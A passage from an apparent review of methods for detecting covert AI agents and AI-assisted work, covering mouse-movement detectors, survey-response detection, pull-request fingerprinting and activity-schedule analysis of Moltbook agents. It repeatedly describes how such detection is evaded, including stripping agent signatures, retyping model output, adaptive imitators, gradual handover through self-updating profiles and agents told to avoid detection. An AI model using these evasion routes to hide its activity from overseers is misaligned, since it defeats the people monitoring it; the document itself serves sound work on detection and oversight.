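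### Rounds of deliberate adaptation

The Munich researchers fixed the five levels in advance, so the imitators did not adapt after being detected. The study shows how one detector performs on increasingly difficult material, but it did not test the detector against an opponent that adapts.

*How Effective Is Mouse Dynamics Against Web Bots?* (2026), published in the journal IEEE Access, has the same design but compares several defences. The researchers recorded mouse movements on two websites of their own and tested three layers of defence against artificial movements and against replays of human recordings:

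- **Trained classifiers.** A random forest trained on labeled examples caught all the artificial movements. It also caught most replays of movements recorded on a different website, because the two sites called for different kinds of movement. Models that had learned only what normal behaviour looks like struggled with those replays.
- **Comparison with history.** This method stretches or squeezes two recordings in time until they line up as well as possible, then measures the remaining difference. It was essential against replays from the same website, where the movements suit the page and look human because a human made them.
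- **Click patterns.** A fixed rule about where clicks should fall on a page worked against recordings from a different website.

None of the three layers was enough on its own. The comparison with history demands the most from an employer, because it requires detailed recordings of how each worker moves the mouse. It might also raise false alarms about workers who repeat the same short task all day, since their movements could nearly match earlier ones. Those false alarms would fall on the people with the most monotonous jobs.

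*Signals in the Noise* (2026) is about finding AI systems that have escaped their operators' control. The three experts interviewed for it all doubted that timing could be a primary sign of such a system, because they thought an agent could easily counter it. The interviews also raised the possibility that an agent with no deadline might split a large task into ordinary steps and end up with human-looking timing by accident. These are opinions, not measurements, but the accidental case fits the view that a change can defeat a detector without anyone intending it.

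*Kinematic Features Are All You Need* (2026), a preprint from a small company called Voidware Studios, describes a detector that used 17 measures to catch more than 99.5% of artificial mouse movements, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. The company then ran five rounds in which an automated opponent that knew what the detector measured searched for movements that would pass. The opponent found no lasting way to evade the detector.

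Taken literally, that is a decay of about zero per round, but the evidence is weak. The same company designed both the detector and the opponent, there were only five rounds, and the 43,216 human movements came from just 29 people. The opponent also generated its movements from a formula, which limited the range it could produce.

In November, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) reported in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* that released detectors missed an agent built to imitate people, and that detectors trained on older imitators did no better than chance on it. An employer therefore can't assume that a detector that worked well against last year's imitators will catch newer ones.

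Tian and Rizoiu let the detector adapt too. They built simulated influence accounts from the behaviour of real ones. Each account chose the emotion of its next post, whether to write or retweet, and how long to wait. The detector read the posts one at a time and decided whether to flag the account, clear it or keep watching. The accounts and the detector took turns learning, in ten versions of the experiment with different starting points and goals.

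The researchers then ranked the resulting accounts from easiest to hardest to catch and trained a new detector on them in that order. The new detector missed 65% fewer of the adaptive accounts than a detector trained only on the archives, at a similar false-alarm rate. Its F1 on real operators absent from its training data was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for the archive-trained detector. Training against simulated opponents therefore also improved detection of new operators who weren't adapting, which is encouraging for an employer that has no recordings of the agent it is looking for.

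Accounts that learned to seek attention became easier to catch because they began the fast, emotional retweeting that had exposed earlier campaigns. A covert agent could also become easier to catch if its most productive way of working is its most recognisable. But accounts that had learned to win attention before the contest began still led in attention after learning to evade detection, so the two goals conflicted only partly.

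These gains come from a closed game in which the accounts could vary three things. A real operator could change something else, such as the number of accounts or the tool that runs them. The main results also compare detectors before and after whole contests, so they don't show the loss per round.

### People's habits change too

A detector can also lose accuracy because people change. *Adaptability of current keystroke and mouse behavioral biometric systems*, by Subash, Song and colleagues, reviews 81 papers on recognising individuals by their typing and mouse use. It lists reasons why a person's behaviour might drift, including practice, ageing, illness, injury, mood and a different keyboard or mouse. A system that compares workers with their own earlier behaviour would then wrongly reject them more often.

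According to Subash and colleagues, researchers generally assume that typing and mouse habits change over the years, but no experiment has shown this. In studies that recorded people in separate sessions, the sessions were at most about 28 days apart, and often only a day or a week. A few data sets cover the same people continuously for months, and one for two and a half years, but nobody has used them to analyse long-term drift.

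Drift in one person's typing is a bigger problem for verifying identity than for finding agents. A student in the FP-Agent study who learned to type 20% faster would still be far slower than any of the agents that typed. Drift matters more when an agent's behaviour is already close to people's, because a small change in people's behaviour could then push many workers over the threshold for being classed as agents.

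Changes that affect a whole workforce at once are more serious. If a company gave everybody dictation software, a detector that treats text without key presses as suspicious could have a much higher false-positive rate the next day. Human activity, like agent activity, can therefore change suddenly when new software is introduced, and the employer controls much of the timing.

AI tools may already be causing a shared change of this kind. In the data collected by Horikawa and colleagues, the median human commit message grew from 7 words in 2020–21 to 8 in 2023–24 and 9 in 2025–26. The typical project's Claude Code messages were still much longer, at 73 words, but detection had become harder. AUROC was 0.84 when the human commits used for comparison came from 2023–24 and 0.79 when they came from 2025–26.

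Some of the later "human" commits may be the work of agents whose signatures somebody had switched off, because the researchers counted any commit without signs of AI help as human. In an older data set that they cite, 5% of contributions labeled human contained explicit traces of an agent. Either way, if human and agent records grow more alike, the total variation distance between them shrinks, and retraining cannot restore the accuracy that the larger distance allowed.

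### What retraining costs

The hard part is getting examples with reliable labels, as it is when retraining after delays, new instructions or a new harness. Malware researchers can have an expert examine a suspicious program. *REPLICANT* tested a method for choosing which new programs are most worth labeling, and it recovered more of the accuracy lost to drift than any other method in the study. An expert examining a suspicious account has no equivalent procedure, short of questioning its owner.

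If the human examples come from the workforce's own recent records and a covert agent has been running one of those accounts, its sessions enter the training data labeled "human", and the detector learns to classify them that way. One such account in 10,000 would hardly affect the detector's overall scores, but a flexible detector might then miss that particular agent.

Profiles that update themselves carry a similar risk. Some of the systems that Subash and colleagues reviewed store a limited number of typing samples for each user and replace the oldest with the newest one that passes. This lets the profile follow a person's habits as they change, but it would also let it follow a gradual handover from a person to an agent if each step were small enough to pass. Few systems adapt at all. Subash and colleagues found none that does so for mouse movements, and they warn that adaptive methods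 need more computing and storage.

Retraining for ordinary drift doesn't protect against deliberate adaptation. In *REPLICANT*, detectors retrained to keep up with new malware remained almost as easy to evade as before. Detectors trained on evasive malware resisted attack but lost nearly as much accuracy to drift as detectors that weren't retrained. Combining the two kinds of training handled drift better but let more attacks through. *REPLICANT* concludes that both have to continue side by side, so an employer facing a determined opponent would be paying for two retraining programmes.

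Every retrained detector also needs a new test for false alarms, because it may wrongly flag different people than the previous version did. If a company tested a detector on all of its 10,000 employees and it flagged nobody, the company could establish only that the false-positive rate was below about 0.03%, and it would have to repeat the test after the next update.

An employer could save some of this effort by retraining only when the records have changed. Tian and Rizoiu developed a way to measure how much two groups of accounts differ from their posting histories alone, without labels. The more two groups differed, the worse a detector trained on one tended to perform on the other, with a correlation of −0.58. An employer could similarly compare this month's workplace records with the training data to judge whether a detector needs another test. This comparison would detect a new browser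 version or a change in how staff work, but probably not one covert agent among thousands of accounts, because a single account hardly changes the average.

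## Field studies of people who work through AI tools

In most of the experiments so far, an agent did the whole task by itself. In ordinary work, a person often asks an agent for a draft, changes a few lines and submits the result. The evidence on whether anyone can detect these hybrid operators comes mainly from paid online surveys and public code, which researchers can observe in large amounts.

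### A survey about drones

For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid 250 people in the United States to answer multiple-choice and open questions about drones and privacy. They recruited participants in July and August 2025 through Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online jobs. A script on the survey page recorded key presses, mouse activity, timing, every switch to another tab, and any text participants copied or pasted. The consent form disclosed the recording.

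There were five versions of the study:

| Version | Platform | People | Suspected of using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| 10 minutes | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| 5 minutes, with a request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| 5 minutes | Mechanical Turk | 49 | 84% |
| 5 minutes, with copying and pasting disabled | Mechanical Turk | 51 | At least 27.5%, by other criteria |

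"Suspected" is the right word, because nobody knew who had really used AI. In a pilot, the researchers had told some of 88 students to use a language model and others not to, hoping to train a detector on the results. But the students behaved too differently from paid participants online, who often browse other websites during a survey. The researchers therefore read through all the records and settled on a few rules. They suspected anyone who did at least one of these things:

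- copied survey text and also pasted text from elsewhere, ignoring short passages of under ten words
- pasted at least once for every open question
- admitted at the end to having used AI

The rules require repeated or substantial copying because 31% of participants copied or pasted something at least once. They could still wrongly flag someone who drafts answers in a word processor, and they would miss someone who sends screenshots of the questions to a model and retypes its answers.

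Asking people whether they had used AI did not help much either. None of the 150 people on Prolific said they had, although the rules flagged five of them. On Mechanical Turk, 39% said they had, but some of them may have been clicking at random.

### Tab switches, clicks and completion time

Xu and Malkin then checked whether other activity records pointed to the same people. They excluded the version with pasting disabled, which left 199 participants, 46 of them suspected.

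One rule flagged everyone who switched tabs at least as many times as there were open questions. It agreed with the suspicions for 79.9% of participants, but labeling everyone human would have agreed for 76.9%. The rule's F1 was only 0.545. These figures imply that it caught 24 of the 46 suspects and flagged 18 of the other 153 people.

Even this result overstates how well the rule works. The suspicions depended partly on pasting, and a participant who pastes text from elsewhere normally has to switch tabs to get it. The rule would probably do worse on office workers, who change windows all day for reasons unrelated to AI.

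Mouse clicks didn't help identify suspects, who averaged 71.8 clicks compared with 69.1 for everyone else. Suspects took longer to finish, with a median of 606.5 seconds compared with 372 for the others, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. An employer who looked for AI users among the fastest workers would have found few of them here.

A bigger problem with all these comparisons is that 41 of the 46 suspects came from Mechanical Turk, so comparing suspects with everyone else mostly compares one platform with another. A rule that ignored behaviour and flagged everyone on Mechanical Turk would have agreed with the suspicions for 93% of participants, with an F1 of 0.86, far better than the tab rule. In the standard version, 41% of Mechanical Turk participants connected from closely related network addresses, so they may not all have been separate people working independently.

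The same thing could easily happen in a company. If most AI users work in one department, a detector can score well by learning to recognise the department.

When the researchers disabled copy and paste, they lost their best evidence of AI use but did not stop it. Keystroke data was missing for 13.7% of participants in that version, probably because they had altered or switched off the script. One answer to "If you could have dinner with anyone, who would it be?" praised the mathematician Ada Lovelace in 72 words. Another 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation.

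### Degrees of AI involvement

A single category for AI use covers very different behaviour. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes partial mediation, in which a participant uses a model for some of the work, such as translation or wording, from full delegation, in which an agent completes the study with little or no supervision. The two lie on a continuum without clear cutoffs. The paper also describes "spillover", in which people behave differently because they expect AI to be around. For example, somebody might avoid phrases that sound like a chatbot. Spillover matters for detection because it changes how human activity looks even when nobody is using AI.

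Rilla and colleagues recommend recording keystrokes, mouse paths and window changes, arguing that people's automatic motor habits are harder to imitate than their writing. They suggest comparing the number of keystrokes with the length of the finished answer, which would expose a 400-character reply produced with a dozen keystrokes. They consider window changes especially useful for spotting partial mediation.

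The drone survey gives little support for relying on window changes alone. Counting key presses is better, but it can show only that text was entered without typing, not where the text came from. Like Humanly's typing detector, it also fails if a participant retypes a model's answer.

The researchers' studies on Prolific show how much the estimate of AI use depends on the method. In a pilot, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. For the main study, the researchers added several safeguards and blocked pasting, and 4.7% of participants still tried to copy or paste. They also hid in the page an instruction to mention hazelnut ice cream, and 16 people, or 1.6%, did so. Only two of those 16 had a low score from reCAPTCHA, Google's service for rating how likely a visitor is to be a bot. The two methods may have been catching different kinds of AI use, or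 one may have often been wrong. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they didn't know who had used AI.

Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, got round this by creating the AI use themselves. They took answers from three surveys run before 2020, which were therefore certainly human, and produced AI versions in three ways. Then they tried six existing detectors of AI text:

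| What the AI did | AUROC of the best detector, by survey |
|---|---|
| Wrote each answer from the question alone | 0.81–0.93 |
| Polished a person's own answer | 0.64–0.74 |
| Filled in the whole survey while imitating a particular respondent | 0.55–0.68 |

The agent that imitated a real respondent was the hardest to detect even though it wrote everything, so detection did not get steadily easier as the AI did more of the work. The agent worked from a description of the respondent's style, interests and level of English, and a final step removed phrases typical of AI.

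Looking at all of a respondent's answers together made this agent easier to detect. It answered optional questions that people skip, and its answers varied less in length. In one survey, its shortest answers were typically six words long, compared with two for people. A simple score based on these differences raised the average AUROC from 0.61 to 0.75. The score caught 28% of the agent's submissions at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 15.5% at a rate of 1%.

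This method is little help in detecting polished answers, because the researchers' polishing step kept the length and content of the person's answers and their choice of questions. An ordinary hybrid operator who writes a rough answer and has a model tidy it up is therefore still hard to detect, and nobody has yet found a good substitute for the text itself.

Asking about AI use worked surprisingly well when an agent completed the survey. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin gave their survey to browser agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity in 270 runs. Google's agent always refused. The other two completed 63 surveys between them and reported using AI in 61, although two of those reports named the wrong product. Telling the agents to avoid detection made them refuse more often. A determined user could instruct an agent to lie or choose one more likely to lie, but asking takes almost no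 effort.

### Naming the agent behind a pull request

Code repositories offer far larger samples. A pull request is a proposal to merge one or more commits (saved changes to the code) into a project. It has a title and description, and other developers can discuss it before someone accepts or rejects it.

Some agents open pull requests from their own accounts. But developers also run agents on their own computers and submit the results under their own names, so the name on a pull request doesn't always show whether a person or an agent wrote it.

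Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, tried to identify which of five AI agents had written a pull request. The data were 33,580 pull requests from AIDev, a public collection. Ghaleb described each one with 41 features, including the length of its description, the style of its commit messages and the density of comments in its code. Using these features, an XGBoost classifier identified the agent with an F1 of 97.2%.

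That figure is a weighted average, in which each agent counts in proportion to its number of pull requests. OpenAI's Codex produced 65% of them, so it dominates the result:

| Agent | Pull requests | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,793 | 0.99 |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,967 | 0.99 |
| Devin | 4,822 | 0.94 |
| Cursor | 1,540 | 0.85 |
| Claude Code | 458 | 0.67 |

The plain average of the five is 0.89. The classifier missed 43% of Claude Code's pull requests and attributed 137 of them to Devin.

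Ghaleb concludes that such fingerprints make it possible to detect agents' work that people submit under their own names. The experiment didn't test this, because it included no work by people. The classifier would have attributed a pull request to an agent even if a person had written all of it.

Identifying a known agent is easier than detecting an undisclosed one, because the classifier has examples of every possible answer and only has to pick the closest. One habit is often enough. Copilot, for instance, starts 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan". Detecting an undisclosed agent requires knowing how thousands of different people write, and the absence of an "Initial plan" commit rules out very little. The agent may also be one that the classifier has no examples of, and the person who submits its work can delete any identifying signs.

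The study's fingerprint for Codex also wrongly included long commit messages with several lines. When Ghaleb (2026) examined the same agents again in *AgenTag*, Codex's messages were unusually short, with a median of 35 characters. The first analysis had measured how much each feature helped the classifier identify an agent, but not whether high or low values pointed to that agent.

Some of the other agents' apparent habits came from their signatures, the lines a tool adds to credit itself. With these lines included, the average share of multi-line messages in a pull request was 84% for Devin and 55% for Copilot. Without them, the shares were 28% and 2%. A classifier trained on the original text would therefore learn partly from signatures, which someone hiding an agent would remove first.

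### Telling agents' pull requests from people's

For *AgenTag*, Ghaleb removed signatures, links to the tools and mentions of the agents' names before training the classifier. The study also added 6,618 pull requests that AIDev labels as human. On samples with equal numbers of agent and human pull requests, the classifier separated agents from people with an F1 of 0.89.

Nearly all of the signal came from the writing. The title and description alone gave an F1 of 0.85, and adding the commit messages raised it to 0.88. The code alone gave 0.65. A company could therefore run such a check without examining code, but it would rely on the part a person can most easily rewrite.

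Horikawa and colleagues found a similar weakness in their much larger collection of commits. When they compared each tool's commits only with human ones of similar size and message length, from the same project and month, AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.54 for Claude Code and from 0.82 to 0.69 for Copilot. So a developer who cuts a long message down to one line may remove most of the evidence that Claude Code was involved.

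The human pull requests came from more popular projects than the agents' did, so Ghaleb checked whether the classifier was merely recognising projects. F1 was 0.86 when the projects were of similar popularity. It was 0.81 in a stricter test, where the classifier used only titles and descriptions and was tested on pull requests from projects absent from training. The difference between agents and people was therefore mostly real, at least in this data.

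A classifier with a balanced F1 of 0.89 would still produce many wrong flags where agents are rare. If agents wrote 6% of pull requests and the classifier was right 89% of the time for both agents and people, only a third of its flags would be correct. The best commit detector that Horikawa and colleagues tested had about the same share of correct flags, but its weighted F1 was 0.92 because human commits made up most of the average.

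*AgenTag* also reports an AUROC of 0.84 for agents that the classifier had never seen. Ghaleb trained the classifier on four agents and measured how well it could tell a fifth agent's pull requests from those of the other four. The test included no human pull requests, so the score doesn't show how well the classifier can tell an unfamiliar agent from a person. A high score means that the new agent's work looked unfamiliar, but a person's work would probably look unfamiliar too. Horikawa and colleagues did compare unfamiliar agents with people, and their AUROC for Claude Code was lower.

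### When "human" labels are wrong

All of these scores depend on knowing which work is human, and some of the labels are wrong. Ghaleb searched the 6,618 "human" pull requests for explicit signs of AI help, such as a line crediting Claude as co-author, and found them in 334, or 5.0%. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues checked the same collection in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) and removed 1,044 pull requests, or 16%. Their count is higher at least partly because they also removed work by ordinary bots. Neither search could detect agents that left no trace.

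A software setting can determine whether an AI agent leaves a trace. Horikawa and colleagues note that Claude Code lets users replace its signature with any text, and that Microsoft changed the default for crediting Copilot in one of its code editors in three consecutive releases. If two developers did the same work with the same agent but with different settings, a data set could label one developer's work as human and the other's as AI.

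Labelling agents' work as human affects a detector's measured accuracy. Suppose a test set contains 2,000 pull requests labelled human, but agents wrote 100 of them. The detector flags 90% of agents' work and 5% of people's.

| Pull requests labelled human | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Really written by people | 1,900 | 95 |
| Really written by agents | 100 | 90 |
| Total | 2,000 | 185 |

The researchers would report a false-positive rate of 185 in 2,000, or 9.25%, when the true rate is 5%. Almost half of the detections they counted as false would be correct. Even a perfect detector would appear to have a false-positive rate of 5%, so nobody could use this test set to show that a detector meets the much lower rates a large employer needs.

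Wrong labels can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose people edited the 100 hidden pull requests until they looked human, and the detector misses all of them. Researchers would count those misses as correct because the pull requests are labeled as human work. If the detector flags 1,800 of another 2,000 pull requests that agents openly wrote, the researchers would report a true-positive rate of 90%. The real rate is 1,800 in 2,100, or 86%.

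Mislabelled commits could have a large effect on published figures. If 5% of the commits that Horikawa and colleagues labelled human came from agents, and their best detector caught these as often as it caught declared agent commits, about 60% of its flags would be right instead of a third. The 5% is only an assumption, since it comes from pull requests and the researchers had already removed commits with recognised signatures. Still, little can be concluded from a precision figure when agents are rare and the human labels are uncertain.

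Wrong labels also weaken a detector that learns from them, though perhaps not drastically. Wang and colleagues' survey score needs a baseline of five answer sets known to come from humans. When they replaced one of the five with an AI's, AUROC fell from 0.751 to 0.730, and when they replaced two, it fell to 0.692.

### Hybrid work among the "human" pull requests

The mislabelled pull requests are useful in one respect, because they allow a rough test on work that people submitted themselves and an agent helped to write. Ghaleb scored every "human" pull request with a classifier that couldn't see the signatures, and reported how many of the high scorers had openly disclosed AI help. From those figures one can work out how often the classifier noticed the disclosed cases:

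| Classifier's estimate that AI wrote it | Flagged, of 334 with disclosed AI help | Flagged, of 6,284 without |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | About 130 (39%) | About 563 (9%) |
| Above 90% | About 34 (10%) | About 53 (0.8%) |

The classifier missed around 60% of the disclosed cases, even though it did well on balanced samples of pull requests from agents and people. At the stricter threshold, which is closer to what an employer would need, it missed 90%.

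This evidence is weak. The classifier was trained on data that labelled such cases human, so it would have learned to do the same. Nobody knows how much of each pull request the AI wrote, and some of the 563 without a disclosure may also have had AI help. Still, this is probably the best available measurement of how well a detector handles hybrid work, and it suggests that agents are much harder to recognise when a person submits the result.

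The true share of "human" pull requests that involved AI may be well above the upper bound Ghaleb gives in the same study. That bound is 10.5%, based on the 693 "human" pull requests that the classifier scored above 50%. Since the classifier misses most of the disclosed cases, it could easily miss most of the undisclosed ones too.

### What a correct answer would be

A developer might ask an agent to fix a bug, reject its first attempt, rewrite two of its functions, shorten the description and submit the pull request under her own name. Researchers who label pull requests by account would label hers human, while those who label by the agent's signature would label it AI unless she had turned the signature off. If a detector flags the pull request as AI, that counts as a success or a false alarm depending on which data set the researchers used.

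Xu and Malkin counted any open-ended answer written with AI help as AI use, even if the model only corrected the grammar, because a researcher can't tell from outside how much the model did. The rule is clear and suits a survey meant to collect people's own words, but in an office where everyone has an AI assistant, it would put nearly the whole staff in one category.

An employer looking for covert agents has the narrower question of whether a real person directs the work and can answer for it. The finished code is poor evidence of that. Horikawa and colleagues cite one study in which 45% of accepted Claude Code pull requests had needed further changes, and another in which people guided an agent more often than they edited its code.

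That guidance may appear in the discussion instead. Duma and colleagues sorted people's review comments using patterns such as an agent's name next to a command like "fix" or "test". In projects with both agent pull requests and ones labelled human, 26% of people's comments on the agents' work were instructions to an agent, compared with 1.6% on the work labelled human. The patterns will have misclassified some comments, but the difference is large. An employer could look for such instructions as a sign that somebody is supervising, but it would have to check who wrote them, since one agent can instruct another.

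Sometimes the available records can't show whether a person or an AI did the work. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed his comment. The contributor replied that they had used AI only for autocompletion. The commits had no AI signature, so a data set that relies on signatures would label them human.

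The missing evidence was on the contributor's computer. A public repository doesn't record what someone asked for, which suggestions they accepted, or what changed afterwards, but an employer could record this for the tools it provides. The employer could then label each stretch of work as typed, generated or revised, and test a detector on the mixed stretches instead of assigning the whole account to one class. This would work only for approved tools. If a worker used an agent on a private laptop and typed in the results, the employer would label all of it human.

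## Field studies of working hours and activity schedules

A person can rewrite an agent's text to remove most signs of the agent, but the log still shows when the account was active. People stop to sleep, eat and take weekends off, while an agent starts whenever a timer or an event such as a message triggers it and can run for as long as somebody pays for the model. Hours are also easy to study, because an employer needs only timestamps, which even a sparse login or email record contains.

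No published study appears to have compared the hours of office workers and agents in the same organisation. The field evidence comes from social media, including a network built for AI agents, and from one agent's activity on GitHub.

### Three ways to measure a schedule

The coefficient of variation works for gaps over days or weeks as well as for those within a session. An account with gaps of 4.0, 4.2, 3.9 and 4.1 hours has a mean gap of 4.05 hours and a standard deviation of 0.11 hours. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives a coefficient of about 0.03, which suggests a timer.

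An account with gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 480 minutes between messages has a mean gap of 97 minutes and a standard deviation of 192, which gives a coefficient of variation of about 2.0. This pattern could come from a person who sends five messages before bed and a sixth on waking, or from a script that posts five times, waits eight hours and starts again.

The longest daily gap is the longest stretch without activity that begins on a given day. For most people it includes a night's sleep.

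The third measure is how widely an account's activity spreads over the hours of the day. Researchers often measure this with entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of actions in each hour. Entropy is 0 bits if all activity happens in one hour, 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight hours, and 4.58 bits if spread evenly over all 24.

These are the results for four invented accounts that act once a minute whenever they are active:

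| Account | Coefficient of variation | Longest daily gap | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker, 9 am to 5 pm | About 15 | 16 hours | 3.0 bits |
| Worker who rotates through three eight-hour shifts | About 15 | Usually 16 hours | 4.6 bits |
| Agent that never stops | 0 | 1 minute | 4.6 bits |
| Agent with a timer set to run from 9 am to 5 pm | About 15 | 16 hours | 3.0 bits |

Spread alone would group the shift worker with the agent that never stops, but the longest gap easily separates them. None of the three measures distinguishes the office worker from the agent that runs only during office hours.

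### People, bots and cyborgs on Twitter

Schedules helped identify automated accounts before anyone had AI agents. In *Detecting Automation of Twitter Accounts*, Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues (2012) collected more than 500,000 accounts and sorted 6,000 of them by hand into equal groups of people, bots and "cyborgs". Cyborg accounts mixed human and automated posts, much as a hybrid operator's account does now.

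People posted mostly on weekdays and in the daytime. Bots posted about as much on every day of the week, and only slightly less late at night. Cyborgs posted most on Mondays and then less and less until Saturday, mainly because the news and blog feeds they forwarded followed that pattern. Some bots already had a setting to post only between chosen hours.

Chu and colleagues measured regularity by how well an account's earlier gaps predict the next one. This measure handles the script above better than the coefficient of variation does. If the cycle of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 480 minutes repeats, the coefficient stays at 2.0, but the next gap soon becomes completely predictable, which is a sign of automation.

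With this measure alone, their classifier correctly sorted 82.8% of accounts into the three groups, compared with 33% for guessing. Adding features such as links and the posting device raised accuracy to 96.0%. The classifier almost never confused people with bots, but it misclassified 3.3% of cyborgs as people and 5.1% as bots.

The labels weren't fully independent of the features, because the researchers counted things like automatic feed updates as signs of a bot when they labeled the accounts. They also ignored timing for accounts with fewer than 100 posts, because short records were too noisy.

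Chu and colleagues thought a bot could imitate human irregularity only by posting much less often. That would hinder a spammer, who needs volume, but it would hardly hinder a covert agent if the agent only has to produce one employee's work.

### Two readings of Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum intended only for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Many of its agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes an agent on a timer called a heartbeat. Each time it wakes, the agent reads the forum and may post or comment. Its owner can also tell it to post at any moment, and an early security flaw let people post directly under an agent's name. So when an agent announced a new religion, readers couldn't tell whether a person had asked for it.

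In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to distinguish autonomous agents from human-influenced ones using the coefficient of variation of the time between posts. Li reasoned that an agent left alone posts at regular intervals, following its heartbeat schedule, while a person who prompts it disrupts that rhythm. Among accounts with enough posts to classify, Li labeled the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1.0 as human-influenced. None of the six famous themes Li traced, which included claims of consciousness and the religion, began with a clearly regular account.

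By contrast, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Form Without Function* that irregular activity came from software sending actions in batches, with idle periods in between. Of the 100 most active agents, 99 were irregular. Median gaps between actions were under four minutes, and 26% of all gaps were under a second. The busiest agent acted 58,995 times, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds.

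| | Li | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 9,838 authors with at least five posts | The 100 most active agents that were still active near the end |
| Period | 14 days | 40 days |
| Actions counted | Posts | Posts and comments |
| Gaps under a second | Left out | Included |
| Irregular gaps read as | A person prompting the agent | Automation |

The two studies disagree partly because they counted different things. An agent that wakes every four hours, writes one post and then adds ten comments five seconds apart has a coefficient close to 0 if we count only posts and above 3 if we count the comments too. It would be classified as autonomous in Li's study and irregular in the other.

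The two studies also asked different questions. Zerhoudi and colleagues have good evidence that software submitted those actions, because no person types a comment every 0.012 seconds. Li wanted to know who decided on the content. Posting speed doesn't show this, because a person could have written the instructions for a script that then posted at any speed.

### Why an unprompted agent can look irregular

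Li's reading has a weakness even when an agent's timer is perfect. Suppose an agent wakes at regular intervals, without anyone prompting it, and posts on a share *p* of those occasions, chosen independently. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts half the time scores 0.71, and one that posts a tenth of the time scores 0.95. An agent scores below 0.5 only if it posts more than three-quarters of the time.

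A better test for a timer is whether the posts fall at the same minutes past the hour, since skipped turns don't disturb that pattern.

Short records cause errors in the other direction. Li accepted authors with as few as five posts, which leave only four gaps to measure. An account with four gaps that posted at random moments would score below 0.5 between 13% and 20% of the time, depending on which standard deviation formula is used. With ten gaps, the chance is at most about 2%. If many of the 9,838 authors were close to the minimum, chance alone could explain a good part of the 15.3%.

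### Does the shutdown validate the method?

Li had no posts of known origin, and signs of human involvement in the text, such as promotional wording, showed no relationship with timing. The paper therefore relies mainly on an outage that followed the exposure of the security flaw by researchers, when Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's access. Among authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concluded that people had come back first, as expected if irregular accounts depend on people.

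Every agent needed a person to reconnect it, including those that ran entirely on a timer. A quick return therefore shows that the owner was paying attention, but the owner might have restored the agent's access in two minutes and then left it alone for a week.

Li also gives the opposite order of return. The share of regular accounts rose to 47.9% between February 3 and 6, which Li says happened because timer-driven agents needed no reconfiguration and resumed before people did. The two explanations contradict each other, yet Li counts both patterns as support for the method.

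The outage probably inflated the scores. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for the whole fortnight, except during the 44 hours offline, would have 73 gaps of four hours and one of 44, giving a coefficient of 1.02. Li would have classed this agent as human-influenced despite its regular schedule. Li reports leaving out gaps under a second but doesn't mention leaving out the outage. If Li kept that gap, agents that posted both before and after the outage would tend to score as irregular, which could explain much of the 87.7%.

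Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of Moltbook's instructions and found that the timer also changed during the study, from four hours to 30 minutes on February 5. If an agent posted every time it woke for five days under each setting, the gaps between its posts would have a coefficient of variation of 1.24, again without anybody prompting it.

Even the length of the shutdown is uncertain. Li's methods section says it lasted from 17:35 on January 31 to 13:25 on February 3, or about 68 hours. The paper's introduction gives the start date as February 1, which would make it about 44 hours. Either way, Moltbook should have been offline for all of February 2, but Li counts 101 comments from four accounts on that day, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike in activity around then. The site may have been only partly offline, or some of the timestamps may be wrong. Li wrote the paper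 in under three weeks and warns that errors may remain.

For these reasons, the 54.8% isn't a usable estimate of how many agents people were steering.

### Irregular accounts that software was running

Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, accepts that a strict rhythm is good evidence of a timer, since a person is unlikely to post on the exact half-hour, day and night, for a week. But Lewis argues that an irregular rhythm doesn't show that there is no timer. An agent may run off schedule because another user mentions it or because the site limits its requests and it tries again later. It may also miss scheduled runs because its owner's laptop shuts down or the money for the model runs out.

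One agent in Lewis's study, eudaemon_0, wrote 310 posts and 6,224 comments over eleven calendar days. The gaps between its comments were highly uneven, and almost half of the comments came within five seconds of the previous one. Two comments, of 704 and 763 characters, arrived less than a millisecond apart, which is faster than any person could have typed them.

Li and Lewis seem to have reached opposite conclusions about another agent. Li traces Moltbook's talk of consciousness to a post on January 28 about error correction in several fields. The post's author had irregular timing, and Li thought the text was consistent with careful writing by a person. The author was probably an agent called Dominus, which had a post with a matching title. Lewis found that on the same night, Dominus submitted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous comment. Software clearly submitted those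 comments, though a person could still have suggested the subject of the post.

The best check is to look at agents whose operators are known. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook with a 20-minute timer. That schedule allows 504 sessions a week, but each agent completed only about 400. When a session hit a limit on computing resources or requests, the researchers restarted it by hand, sometimes at a different frequency. Their logs would therefore contain irregular gaps caused by a person, although that person was only keeping the agent running.

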